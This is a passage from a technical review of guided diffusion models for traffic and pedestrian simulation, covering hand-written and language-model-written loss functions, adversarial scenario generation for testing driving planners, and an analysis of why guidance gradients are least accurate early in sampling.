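The base model in Zhong and colleagues' system, CTG, was trained on nuScenes, which has 5.5 hours of recorded driving in two cities. It generates accelerations and turning rates, and a simple vehicle model converts them into positions, so a guided plan can't make a car jump sideways. At each of 100 denoising steps, the program takes the predicted mean of the next noisy state, computes the resulting path, scores it against the rule and moves the mean along the gradient of that score. It clips the move to a limit that follows the noise schedule. For rules about several cars, it denoises all of them together and moves each car's plan using its part of the gradient. Finally, it keeps the best-scoring of several guided samples.

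Zhong and colleagues ran 100 scenes for 20 seconds each in closed loop, meaning each car followed the start of its plan and then replanned from wherever it was, twice a second. The table's first column of numbers compares random samples with guided ones, in each rule's own units. A failure is a car that collides or leaves the road. Realism deviation is the distance between the simulated and recorded distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and lower is better.

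| Rule | Violation, unguided → guided | Failure rate | Realism deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | – | 0.301 | 0.396 |
| speed limit | 1.380 → 0.019 | 0.165 | 0.359 |
| target speed | 2.662 → 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.855 |
| no collision | 0.172 → 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.569 |
| stay on the road | 0.369 → 0.341 | 0.455 | 0.501 |
| reach a waypoint | 7.052 → 1.943 | 0.387 | 0.564 |
| stop region, with stay on the road | 2.573 → 0.528, 0.369 → 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.288 |

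The speed rules worked best. They set each car's target speed to half its recorded speed, as in a traffic jam, so some loss of realism was unavoidable. They also halved or nearly halved the failure rate, perhaps because slower cars crash less.

The rule for staying on the road barely changed the measure it was meant to improve, and 50% more cars failed than with no rule. The formula may be part of the reason. It requires a minimum distance from every off-road point, and a car that has already left the road has such points all around it, so the gradient doesn't point back to the road.

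Zhong and colleagues also tested guidance and selection separately on the speed limit. Keeping the best of several unguided samples only cut the violation from 1.380 to 1.327, while guidance without selection cut it to 0.039. Selection did much better for the planners in the previous section, but here the base model rarely produced a compliant sample. They also applied the same loss to the finished plans of BITS, a competing traffic model. This cut the violation from 0.188 to 0.033 but raised failures from 0.256 to 0.487, because no denoising steps followed to repair the damage, as they do in guided diffusion.

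### Losses for pedestrians

In *Trace and Pace*, Rempe, Luo and colleagues (2023) steered a pedestrian model called TRACE with handwritten geometric losses, and also tried a learned value function. TRACE predicts five seconds of walking at ten positions per second.

The simplest loss is the distance between a waypoint and the person's position at a set time. If the person may arrive at any time, the loss becomes a weighted sum of squared distances:

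J = Σ_j δ_j ‖s_j − p‖², with δ_j ∝ exp(−‖s_j − p‖)

Here p is the waypoint and s_j is the position at step j. The weights δ_j sum to 1 and are largest for the steps closest to the waypoint, so the gradient mostly bends that part of the path towards it. When the waypoint lies beyond the five-second plan, the loss instead penalises too little progress towards it, given a preferred walking speed and an urgency setting between 0 and 1.

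Rempe and colleagues keep people apart by treating each person as a disc and penalising overlap. Making the discs larger than the people produces social distance. Obstacles need a different penalty, because a yes-or-no test for whether a person overlaps a wall provides no useful gradient. The program lays a 10 × 10 grid of points over the person's bounding box. For every point inside the wall, it finds the distance d to the nearest grid point outside the wall and adds 1 − d/b to the loss, where b is the box's diagonal. When differentiating, it holds the points inside the wall fixed, as if they belonged to the wall, so the gradient pushes the rest of the person away from them. Otherwise, both sets of points would move together and the gradient would be useless.

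The loss for a group is (distance to a companion − desired distance)², where the companion is usually the nearest group member. One person leads, and the program blocks the leader's gradient because the leader would otherwise move towards the followers as much as they move towards the leader.

Rempe and colleagues compared evaluating a rule on the noisy mean, as CTG and Diffuser do, with evaluating it on the clean estimate, as TRACE does, using the same losses for both. TRACE backpropagates the loss through the base model to the noisy state, shifts the clean estimate by the resulting gradient and computes the next step from there. The waypoint test used synthetic crowds and set each target at the person's recorded position four seconds ahead, an easy goal for the base model. The researchers also tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of generative model, which they steered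 by optimising its internal code for each sample.

| Method | Waypoint error | Collisions between people | Deviation in forward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of several unguided samples | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.013 |
| guidance at the noisy mean | 0.129 | 0.110 | 0.038 |
| guidance through the clean estimate | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| VAE with optimisation | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.031 |

Using the clean estimate reduced the waypoint error by about a fifth and the distortion of acceleration by two thirds. The reduction in distortion seems more important, since the VAE came closer to the waypoints but produced less natural motion. The choice made little difference to avoidance. Collisions between people fell to 0.000 either way, and collisions with obstacles fell to 0.015 or 0.014.

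In traffic the difference can be much larger. *Controllable Safety-Critical Closed-loop Traffic Simulation via Guided Diffusion* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) found that cars guided at the noisy mean often stopped on the road. They covered 11.8 metres on average, against 56.8 with the clean estimate. They still scored better on realism (0.55 against 0.96, where lower is better), because most recorded driving involves little acceleration and a stopped car has none.

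Rempe and colleagues also tried targets that conflict with the base model's learned behaviour. On real street scenes from nuScenes, they moved the waypoints at random, so that pedestrians had to leave the pavement or step into the road to reach them. They varied the training data by adding crowd recordings (ETH/UCY), in which people move more freely but which have no maps. They also varied how strongly the map and the other people influenced the base model's predictions. "Reduced" in the table means that they averaged the noise predictions made with and without these inputs.

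| Training data | Influence of surroundings | Error, ordinary waypoints | Error, moved waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes only | reduced | 0.421 | 0.977 |
| nuScenes and crowds | full | 0.551 | 1.129 |
| nuScenes and crowds | reduced | 0.366 | 0.802 |

Although the waypoint loss is equally valid on and off the pavement, the error more than doubled off the pavement in every row. A written rule can specify any movement, but the base model still has to produce it, and people in the nuScenes recordings mostly keep to the pavement. Adding data with freer movement and weakening the influence of the map both helped, but even the best combination left the error more than twice as large as on ordinary waypoints.

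### Staying 10 to 30 metres behind another car

A single following distance is enough to show how such losses behave. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023), where a language model writes the code, includes the rule that vehicle A should always keep within 10 to 30 metres of vehicle B. Suppose a person writes it for a car that should follow B in the same lane. Let g be the gap, B's position along the lane minus A's. A natural loss for each moment of the plan is

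J(g) = max(0, 10 − g)² + max(0, g − 30)²

| Gap | Loss | Slope dJ/dg | Effect of guidance on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 | −10 | drops back |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | none |
| 40 m | 100 | 20 | closes up |

The gradient is zero throughout the permitted band, which is usually what the rule's author wants, because the base model can then drive normally. But the gradient also shrinks as A approaches the band. At 30.5 metres the slope is only 1, so guidance may leave A slightly too far back. The author might therefore write the rule for 12 to 28 metres instead.

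The STL version of the same rule, the smaller of g − 10 and 30 − g, is also a correct translation of the sentence, but it produces different driving. Although A complies at 12 metres with a margin of 2, the slope there is still 1, so guidance keeps pushing A back until the gap reaches 20.

The gap also depends on both cars. If the program guides both, the gradient pushes B forward as hard as it holds A back. The rule's author then has to block the part of the gradient that acts on B, as Rempe and colleagues do for the leader of a group.

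The word "behind" is harder to express as a formula. Suppose the loss uses the straight-line distance, |g|, and A starts 5 metres in front of B. Guidance pushes A further ahead, to 10 metres, where the loss is zero although A is still in front. Using the signed gap corrects this, but its gradient drives A backwards through B. A collision penalty, say 400·exp(−g²/32), prevents that, but A now moves forward until the slopes of the gap term and the penalty cancel, about 7.3 metres ahead of B, and stays there with a loss of 375. The loss is almost zero behind B, but to get there A would have to cross a ridge of just over 500. Increasing the guidance strength doesn't help, because it multiplies both slopes and leaves the balance point where it was. Letting B pass in the next lane would solve the problem, but a formula with only one dimension can't guide A sideways.

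The exponential shape of that penalty follows Chang and colleagues, who weight the distance along a car's heading and the distance across it separately. When they replaced their formula with CTG's collision loss, which treats cars as discs, the collision rate rose from 4.21% to 30.82%. Both formulas are meant to prevent collisions, but the choice between them mattered more than most differences between guidance methods.

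Even a well-behaved formula constrains only the behavior written into it. For example, CTG satisfied the language model's distance rule with a measured violation of 0.000, but 34.3% of the cars crashed or left the road.

### Rules for planners and for staged emergencies

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies written rules to the self-driving car itself. Its Diffusion Planner generates eight seconds of the car's path, together with predictions for the neighbouring vehicles. Each loss, called an energy in the paper, is evaluated at the clean estimate. There are separate energies for collisions, the drivable area, target speed and comfort.

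The collision energy includes refinements from years of practice. For a neighbour at distance D, the program computes x = max(1 − D/r, 0), where r is the distance at which the neighbour starts to matter, and adds a penalty of exp(ωx) − ωx. The slope in x is proportional to exp(ωx) − 1, so the push is zero at distance r and grows smoothly, then steeply, as the gap closes. The program divides by the number of contributing points, which keeps the gradient about the same size whether the cars come close once or for several seconds. Zheng and colleagues recommend these properties for written rules in general. They also advise steering speed and acceleration indirectly, through positions, for example by shortening a car's path to slow it down.

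The energies can be added together at sampling time. In one case, with the collision energy alone, the car left the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Adding the drivable-area energy kept it on the road and clear of the other vehicle. In another case, the car's speed settled close to a requested range of 10 to 14 m/s. These cases are illustrations and don't compare measured collision rates with and without guidance, so they show that the energies can work together but not how often they do.

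Two of the printed formulas also show how easily a written rule can go wrong. The comfort energy, as published, penalises jerk below the limit instead of above it. Since the guided car's ride became smoother, the code presumably has the sign right. The target-speed energy is

max(v − v_low, 0)² + max(v_high − v, 0)²

which should cost nothing inside the range. With bounds of 10 and 14 m/s it costs 16 at either end and 8 at 12, so it steers every car to the middle. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, reprint it unchanged.

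Pal and colleagues use a similar model for the opposite purpose as well. They steer one nearby car into dangerous manoeuvres to test a separate planner, in the closed-loop simulator of nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. They write a separate objective for each kind of danger:

- For a cut-in, the loss is the squared sideways distance between the adversary and the centre of the tested car's lane. It switches on once, when the two cars reach a set distance along the road, and then stays on.
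- For braking, the loss penalises any progress beyond k·v*·Δt after k steps of length Δt, where v* is a target speed that the program lowers gradually. At a target of 5 m/s, a car that plans to cover 24 metres in the next two seconds is 14 metres over.
- For time to collision, the program assumes that both cars hold their speed and heading, and rewards a closest approach that is both near and soon.

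The plain form of the third objective aimed the adversary at the tested car's current position, which led to abrupt crashes that no planner could avoid. Pal and colleagues added a lead time, so the program compares the adversary's position at step k with the tested car's position some steps later. The adversary then heads for where the tested car will be, and the planner has time to react.

Guidance rules can also apply objectives in sequence. If a car is too far ahead for a cut-in to matter, it brakes first and changes lanes once the gap falls below a threshold. Applying both losses from the start would pull the car sideways while it was still far away.

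In 25 hand-picked scenes that combined cut-ins and braking, adding a guided adversary lowered Diffusion Planner's nuPlan score from 80.49 to 67.29 and raised its at-fault collision rate from 4% to 23%. The score of Pal and colleagues' own planner fell further, from 84.65 to 53.96. The staged traffic clearly made driving harder, but the baseline had no adversary at all, and an unguided one would have been a cleaner comparison. The published figures also don't include how often the adversary completed the manoeuvre it was steered towards.

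### What the author has to supply

The author of a written rule has to make several decisions and obtain some measurements:

- The quantity to score. As the following-distance example shows, a signed gap and a straight-line distance can send the same car in opposite directions.
- Thresholds. nuScenes doesn't record speed limits, so Zhong and colleagues set each scene's limit at the speed that three quarters of its moving vehicles stayed below.
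- Weights, whenever several rules apply. When Rempe and colleagues added obstacle and pedestrian avoidance to a waypoint, collisions between people fell from 0.093 to 0.009, but the waypoint error doubled from 0.105 to 0.211. Someone has to decide whether that is a good trade.
- Triggers, for behaviour that should start at a particular moment, and some record that it has already happened.
- Scene variables. The program needs the road's edges, the lane centres and every relevant vehicle's position, now and over the whole plan. Zhong and colleagues had to place their own stop regions, as 20-metre squares along each car's recorded path.

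Future positions are the hardest of these to obtain. The planner under test is a separate program, so Chang and colleagues predict its path with the same diffusion model that drives the other cars. If the planner brakes when the model expects it to keep driving, the gradient steers the adversary towards an empty stretch of road.

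## Guidance rules written by a language model

A person who writes guidance rules has to know how the program stores trajectories, which coordinates it uses and which formulas have a useful gradient. In 2023 Zhong's group followed CTG with CTG++, in which a language model writes the rules, so the user doesn't need to know these details. The user types a request such as "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2", OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a loss function in Python, and the gradient of that function steers the base model.

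### From a request to a gradient

The prompt printed in *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* gives GPT-4 four things:

- The format of the answer. The function must accept an array with six numbers for every vehicle, sample and time step (two for position, then speed, heading, acceleration and turning rate) and return a loss for each sample.
- Descriptions of six helper functions. They convert between a car's own coordinates and shared ones, pick out one car, or project a path onto the current, left or right lane.
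- Two example pairs, each a request with its code. One keeps a car's acceleration below a limit, and the other keeps one car on the left of another.
- The user's request.

When asked to keep one car 10 to 30 metres from another, GPT-4 wrote a loss function that converts both paths to shared coordinates, computes the straight-line distance d between the cars at each time step, and averages max(0, 10 − d) + max(0, d − 30) over the time steps. Unlike the gradient of a squared loss, the gradient of this loss with respect to d has the same magnitude at any distance outside the band.

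PyTorch, the library that runs the code, can differentiate these operations automatically. It carries the gradient from the positions back through the vehicle model to the accelerations and turning rates that the base model generates. The rest works as it does for a hand-written rule. GPT-4 writes the code only once. A ten-second simulation with two plans per second and 100 denoising steps per plan has 2,000 guided steps, and no gradient passes through the language model in any of them. This saves computation, but GPT-4 never receives the resulting traffic, so it can't detect mistakes.

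Later systems use the language model differently. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), it supplies only anchor points for the vehicles' paths, and the losses keep a fixed form. In *VLS* (2026), a vision-language model writes a separate reward function for each stage of a robot's task.

### What the CTG++ experiments tested

Zhong's group drew 100 scenes from nuScenes and tested two rules written by GPT-4 and six temporal-logic rules from CTG. The GPT-4 rules required scenes with two moving cars that were roughly aligned and 10 to 30 metres apart at the start and two seconds later. That left 40 scenes for the distance rule and 50 for the collision rule. In the table, violation is the average number of metres outside the range for the distance rule, and the share of scenes without the requested crash for the collision rule. BITS only ranks its samples by the loss, while BITS+opt also uses the loss gradient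 to adjust finished plans.

| Model | Distance: violation | Distance: failure rate | Collision: violation | Collision: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITS | 2.615 | 0.183 | 0.660 | 0.176 |
| BITS+opt | 0.000 | 0.240 | 0.130 | 0.277 |
| CTG | 0.000 | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.356 |
| CTG++ | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.264 |

The distance rule was an easy test, because the chosen pairs already complied at the start.

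Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions excluding the requested collision from the failure rate, so both cars in each requested crash presumably count as failures. In a scene with ten moving cars, those two would add 0.2 to the rate, so most of CTG++'s 0.264 may come from crashes the rule was meant to cause. Consistent with this, BITS had both the lowest failure rate and the fewest requested crashes. CTG and CTG++ can still be compared because both produced the requested crash in every scene. The gap between CTG's 0.356 and CTG++'s 0.264 should therefore reflect unrequested accidents. CTG++ has fewer of these, probably because its base model predicts all the cars jointly, whereas CTG's predicts each car separately.

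CTG++ had the lowest failure rate on five of the six temporal-logic rules and tied for the lowest on the other. But these experiments compare traffic models that all used the same loss code for a given rule, so they don't show how often GPT-4 writes a correct rule. Two requests are also too few to show this.

### Code that runs but means the wrong thing

Zhong's group report that their system takes about a minute to generate each scene, can't handle requests that involve much of the map, and can't automatically detect code that runs but has the wrong meaning. Their appendix prints several of GPT-4's functions in full, and even some of those listed as successes have the wrong meaning.

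The printed loss for "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2" is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the distance between the cars' centres in metres. A comment in the code describes a penalty on distances greater than the collision radius, which would be max(0, d − 1), so the subtraction is reversed. When the cars are 20 metres apart, the printed loss and its gradient are zero, and guidance has no effect. When the centres are less than a metre apart, minimising the loss pushes the cars away from each other. This function could hardly have caused a crash in all 50 scenes, so the experiment presumably used a different version. GPT-3.5's answer to the same request has the same reversal with a radius of 2 metres, and the appendix also marks that answer as correct.

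Another rule listed as a success is meant to produce a collision "from behind". GPT-4's code multiplies a yes-or-no test for collision by a penalty for being in front. The test provides no gradient, and the product is zero, a perfect score, whenever the cars don't touch.

The appendix also presents two failures. In one, a car should cut in from the left lane, but the code rewards only getting ahead of the other car, not moving into its lane. The appendix doesn't mention that the code's test for "behind and on the left" selects a car behind and on the right, under the sign convention of the left-side example in the prompt. The loss is therefore zero from the start in the situation the user described.

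The other failed request was for two cars to move to the rightmost lane one by one and then turn right at the next intersection. No helper function locates an intersection, and the code leaves out the turn. It also pulls both cars towards the next lane on the right at the same time, instead of one by one. If a car has no lane to its right, the helper function returns the car's own path, and the loss is zero, as though the car had complied.

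GPT-4 is an old model, so these examples are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes. But they show that people can read a faulty loss and approve it. Testing each collision loss on two known plans, one with the crash and one with the cars far apart, would have exposed the fault in all three, because the plan without the crash scores at least as well as the plan with it.

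### Choosing a level of danger and repairing the code

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LD-Scene*, built a system for one kind of request, a car that crashes into a self-driving car under test. GPT-4o answers in three steps:

1. It classifies the request as weak, medium or strong. Words such as "gentle" indicate weak, words such as "aggressive" or "high-speed" indicate strong, and unclear requests count as medium.
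2. It chooses a weight for each loss, between 0 and 1 for weak, 1 and 10 for medium, and 10 and 100 for strong.
3. It completes a code template. The template already contains losses that keep cars apart and on the road, so GPT-4o only has to write the loss for the attack.

The program then runs the function in a closed-loop test. If Python raises an error, GPT-4o receives the code and the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Peng and colleagues present this as a fix for the incorrect code that CTG++ sometimes produced. But this check can only catch code that fails to run, so the reversed collision loss would pass.

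The base model denoises a compressed code for each car's future, and a decoder turns the codes into trajectories. The gradient passes back through the decoder to the estimate of the clean code. The attack loss changes only the attacker's code, so the program cannot steer other cars into the crash.

With all the losses in place, LD-Scene's attacker hit the tested car in 40.75% of scenes, compared with 24.72% for AdvSim and 22.69% for Strive, two earlier methods that search for dangerous trajectories. LD-Scene's attacker also left the road less often, but it hit a third car in 4.93% of scenes, compared with less than 1% for both earlier methods. Because those methods differ from LD-Scene in much more than who wrote the loss, a hand-written attack loss on the same base model would have been a better test of GPT-4o's contribution.

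The ablation removes losses one group at a time:

| Losses in use | Requested crash | Attacker off the road | Other cars off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.26% | 11.44% | 20.24% |
| attack loss from GPT-4o | 39.68% | 13.15% | 19.56% |
| plus realism losses for the attacker | 39.18% | 10.68% | 18.66% |
| plus realism losses for the other cars | 40.75% | 12.52% | 17.95% |

The loss that GPT-4o wrote accounts for nearly all of the crashes, so its gradient was clearly useful. Peng and colleagues did not test the method without the reasoning steps or without the repair loop, so the experiments don't show whether either one helps.

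The danger levels partly worked. Crashes rose from 30.63% at the weak level to 40.75% at medium, then fell slightly to 39.33% at strong, while the attacker's acceleration increased at each level. The three requests also described different manoeuvres, from a low-speed collision to overtaking and hitting the car at high speed, so the weights may not have caused the differences. Because the prompt applies its ranges to every weight, asking for a stronger attack also strengthens the losses that keep cars apart and on the road. This works more like raising the guidance strength than changing priorities.

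### Dropping the gradient

Several of the faulty functions above failed because they had no slope where the sampler needed one. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-ES*, avoid this requirement by using the reward only to compare finished plans:

1. Draw 128 eight-second paths from a diffusion model trained on recorded driving.
2. Score each path with the reward function.
3. Draw 128 paths from this set, with probability proportional to exp(τR), where R is the reward and τ sets how strongly it counts.
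4. Add a little noise to each path and denoise it again, which produces variants that still resemble real driving.
5. Repeat for 20 rounds with less noise each time, and keep the best path.

The reward can now contain yes-or-no tests, run a small simulation of the car, and keep state from one plan to the next. For an instruction such as "Once ahead of car 4 change to the left lane", the language model writes a Python generator, a function that pauses and later resumes where it stopped. The generator waits over successive plans until the car is ahead of car 4, then changes the target lane. The language model only adds to or reweights a hand-written reward that already covers collisions, staying on the road and similar matters. The language model's prompt contains 24 example pairs.

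Diffusion-ES scored 92 on nuPlan's closed-loop benchmark, matching PDM-Closed, the best earlier planner. The next best scored 77. Diffusion-ES used only the hand-written reward in this test, so the result shows that the search works but not that a language model can write the objective.

Eight further tasks use instructions in words, including overtaking, yielding and weaving through dense traffic. Yang and colleagues ran each task ten times with random changes to the other cars' behaviour. They judged success by the outcome instead of the generated reward. In a cut-in, for example, the car had to end up in front of the target car and in its lane. Diffusion-ES beat PDM-Closed, and on four of the eight tasks it also beat a version of PDM-Closed that can change lanes. Since all the planners optimised the same generated code, the successes are evidence that the code was good enough to produce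 the manoeuvre.

However, a person had already worked out much of the manoeuvre. The instruction for the cut-in was "Slow down. Car 2 will slow for you. Change two lanes to the left", whereas in CTG++ GPT-4 had to work out the steps from the words "cut in". In the prompt's examples, a sentence like "Car 2 will slow for you" makes the planner predict that the other car will drive at half its speed, but doesn't slow that car.

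One of the 24 example programs is wrong. The instruction is to change lanes once car 2's speed is lower than the limit, but the code waits while the speed is lower and changes lanes when it no longer is. Language models copy the patterns in their examples, so an error like this could spread to new code.

Yang and colleagues also compared their search with gradient guidance on a simple lane-following task with a differentiable reward. With search, the average lane error was 0.61 and the speed error was 0.79; with gradient guidance, they were 1.22 and 0.96. Search took 5.85 seconds per plan, compared with 1.11 for a single run of the diffusion model. A reduced version took half a second and still scored 91 on nuPlan.

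### How often the objective is right

The most encouraging figures come from *SEES* (2026), a system that retrains robot policies on the tasks they most often fail. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, receives the task instruction, the names of the relevant objects and a description of the simulator's query functions, and writes a check that returns true when the task is complete. For a grasping task, the check can just query the simulator to see whether the robot is holding the object.

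Across 900 attempts at 18 kitchen tasks, these generated checks agreed with the benchmark's official ones on 97.8% of individual moments and on the final outcome of 95.9% of attempts. They agreed on every outcome for 13 tasks, so their agreement on the other five averaged about 85%.

A function can recognise success reliably and still be useless as a loss. The collision code printed in CTG++ works as a test, because its value is positive exactly when the cars' centres are within a metre of each other. It fails as a loss because its slope is zero outside that distance and points the wrong way inside it. Besides separating finished tasks from unfinished ones, which is all a check has to do, a loss has to rank the unfinished states so that each small improvement leads towards success and not into an obstacle. The SEES comparison contains no evidence about such rankings.

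It also used attempts from a single policy that was not steered towards a high score on the generated check. A sampler that uses a score for guidance or search will favour whatever scores well, including cases where the generated and official checks disagree.

SEES uses its checks as a reward for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the reward to have a gradient but, like search, does need occasional successes. If one plan in 1,000 succeeds, 88% of random sets of 128 plans contain no success, and a yes-or-no reward gives every plan in such a set the same score. A learned value function could turn such a check into a gradient, as in the earlier example of the drifting car, but only if it has enough successful examples to learn from.

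Most published counts of errors in meaning come from tasks similar to writing guidance code, rather than from guidance code itself. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write input files for physics simulations and compared the encoded equations with the intended ones. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) translate sentences into linear temporal logic, which is related to signal temporal logic but lacks its numerical margins. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) translates five deliberately ambiguous sentences into signal temporal logic, which CTG uses. *TrafficAlign* (2026) converts descriptions of traffic scenes into a formal language.

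| Source | What the model wrote | Runs or is well formed | Has the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | physics simulations, repaired from error messages | 74–83% | 35–43% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | linear temporal logic | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | aerospace requirements in logic, by GPT-4o | not reported | 49 of 112 |
| *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* | signal temporal logic, by ChatGPT | not reported | 11 of 14 |
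| *TrafficAlign* | formal traffic scenes | not reported | 107 of 120 free of invented content |
| *SEES* | success checks for robot tasks | not reported | 95.9% of outcomes agree |

The error rates vary too widely for any single one to apply to guidance code. The SEES checks probably did well because the conditions were simple and the simulator already had functions for most of them. Translations into logic did much worse, often because the model misread how the parts of a sentence relate in time. GPT-4o, for example, treated "unless" as a plain negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that failed translations left out part of the requirement 32 times and had wrong syntax only twice. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the requirement was violated. A guidance rule with that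 fault would give a perfect score to some plans that violate the intended requirement.

Song and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant to LD-Scene's repair loop. They ran the same three models with two kinds of feedback. When the models received only error messages, as GPT-4o does in LD-Scene, about 40% of all 220 cases ran with the wrong physics. When the models received a list of differences between the equations in the code and those they had extracted from the request, the share fell to 28–31%, and more simulations ran. The equations can be compared this way because each block of the simulation language stands for a known term in an equation. Temporal logic has a similar fixed structure, but a loss written in free-form Python does not.

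For such code, a trained checker may be more practical. *SemOPT* (2026) trains one for optimisation programs, using correct programs and faulty ones that still run and return an answer. To cover rare mistakes, it also makes small changes to correct programs and trains the checker to score the altered versions lower. Reversing a subtraction in a correct collision loss would produce the same kind of training example.

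## Why both kinds of gradient are least accurate early in sampling

A guidance function can steer badly even if it scores every finished sample correctly, because it must also steer samples that are still mostly noise and could become many different finished samples. A written rule usually scores the clean estimate, which is the average of those possible samples. A learned value function predicts the score from the noisy state, but its predictions reflect the dataset it learned from. Both approximations work well near the end of sampling, when the outcome is almost settled, but are worst near the start, when the sampler determines coarse structure such as which side of an obstacle a path takes.

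### The exact gradient as a covariance

Kim derives both errors from one formula. Under the flow schedule, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = ((1 − t)/t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

The covariance is taken over the posterior, the distribution of finished samples that x_t could still become. By Bayes' rule, moving x_t changes the log-probability of each finished sample x_0 at the rate ((1 − t)/t²)(x_0 − x̂_0), so samples that lie in the direction of the move become more likely. Multiplying this rate by the reward and averaging over the posterior gives the covariance. Guidance should therefore push x_t to the right if the possible samples on the right have higher rewards than those on the left.

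Adding λ times this gradient to the score moves the clean estimate by t²/(1 − t) times the amount added. This factor cancels the fraction in the gradient, so the clean estimate moves by λ·Cov[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]. In the earlier example, a car is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and the critic scores are 2 and 10, respectively. The covariance is ½·(−1)·(2 − 6) + ½·1·(10 − 6) = 4, so with λ = 1 the clean estimate moves from 0 to 4, as before.

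Putting x_0 itself in place of the reward gives the derivative of the clean estimate:

D = ((1 − t)/t²) · Cov[x_0 | x_t]

The posterior narrows as sampling proceeds. When the base distribution is N(0, 1), the posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.99 at t = 0.9 to 0.71 at t = 0.5 and 0.11 at t = 0.1. An error that grows with the posterior's width is therefore largest at the start.

These formulas give the gradient of the expected reward. Exact steering requires the gradient of the soft value instead, and the difference causes a separate error, described below.

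### The error of a rule at the clean estimate

Guidance through the clean estimate uses Dᵀ∇r(x̂_0). Since D is a covariance, this equals the exact formula with the reward replaced by its tangent at the clean estimate, the straight line (or plane) that touches the reward there. The error is therefore

−((1 − t)/t²) · Cov[x_0, r(x_0) − tangent(x_0) | x_t]

which is the part of the reward that is nonlinear over the samples still possible. Late in sampling, a smooth reward is almost straight over the narrow posterior and the error vanishes. Early on, the posterior may span several modes.

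The car example shows how large the error can be. The clean estimate is 0, which means driving straight ahead. Two rewards can both give 2 on the left and 10 on the right but produce different guidance. If the reward follows the line 6 + 4x between the two sides, the tangent matches it exactly and guidance makes the correct move of 4. If the reward is 0 for every path near the middle, because those paths hit the obstacle, its slope there is 0 and guidance does nothing. The gradient therefore depends on how the rule scores driving straight ahead, which the base model never does.

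The clean estimate is still worth using because the raw gradient at the noisy state can push samples away from the data. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies data that fill only a small subspace of all possible arrays of numbers, as images and movements roughly do. If the sampler evaluates the reward at the noisy state and adds the raw gradient, any part of the gradient that points out of the subspace goes straight into the sample. The paper proves that when the reward is linear and its gradient is perpendicular to the subspace, the finished samples stay displaced from the subspace by a fixed amount, even though the base model keeps pulling them back.

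A gradient that passes through the clean estimate cannot push a sample out of a flat subspace that contains all the data, because the gradient is multiplied by D, and the covariance of samples in that subspace has no component outside it. For example, if the base model produces only grey pictures, a reward for blueness evaluated at the noisy state would tint them, whereas the same reward evaluated at the clean estimate can only make them lighter or darker. Guo and colleagues proved this for any data distribution in a flat subspace. Real data lie on curved surfaces, so the protection is only approximate, but it is consistent with the smaller distortion that Rempe and colleagues measured when they guided TRACE through the clean estimate.

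When the scoring function is a network, the gradient's accuracy also depends on how the network was trained. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues steered an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird" with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on clean pictures. In one run, small changes made by following the gradient brought the classifier's loss as low as it is for real photographs of indigo birds, but the picture contained no such bird.

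They also left out the diffusion model and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background. The classifier trained on noisy images produced something resembling the target bird, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. They attribute the difference to smoothness. Averaging a bounded loss over Gaussian noise of size σ_t limits how steeply it can change, and doubling the noise halves the limit, so a classifier trained at high noise has fewer sharp slopes for guidance to exploit. As a partial remedy, they average the gradient over several randomly shifted, resized or recoloured copies of the clean estimate. With ten copies, the target's colour and shape began to appear.

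That problem arises in networks with thousands of inputs. A written rule about the distance between two cars has few inputs and probably allows fewer such shortcuts, but its tangent can be just as inaccurate.

### The error of a learned value

A value network trained by regression predicts the average reward under its training data, while guidance needs the average under the base model's own samples. Writing q for the training data and p for the base model, Kim obtains the error

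((1 − t)/t²) · (Cov_q − Cov_p)[x_0, r(x_0) | x_t]

Late in sampling, the noisy state nearly determines the finished sample, whichever distribution it came from, so the difference between the posteriors vanishes. Early on, the noisy state carries little information about the finished sample, so each posterior is close to the whole distribution behind it, and the network steers according to what earns a high reward in the dataset.

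Suppose the reward is 1 if the car goes right and 0 otherwise. The base model goes right half the time in this scene, but only 10% of the cars in the value network's training data did. At x_t = 0, the covariance is 0.5 under the base model and 0.18 under the training data, so the guidance has the correct direction but is only about a third as strong as it should be. The direction can also be wrong if a feature that correlates with high scores in the dataset correlates with low scores among the samples for this prompt.

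The stitched value model described earlier has such a mismatch. It joins the first blocks of the frozen image generator to the later blocks of a reward model. It is trained on noised images from public datasets with an empty prompt, whereas the generator it steers produces images for a specific prompt.

Training on the base model's own samples, as Li and colleagues do for soft value-based decoding, removes the mismatch. But each regression target is still the reward of one finished sample, and at high noise those rewards vary widely around the average the network has to learn.

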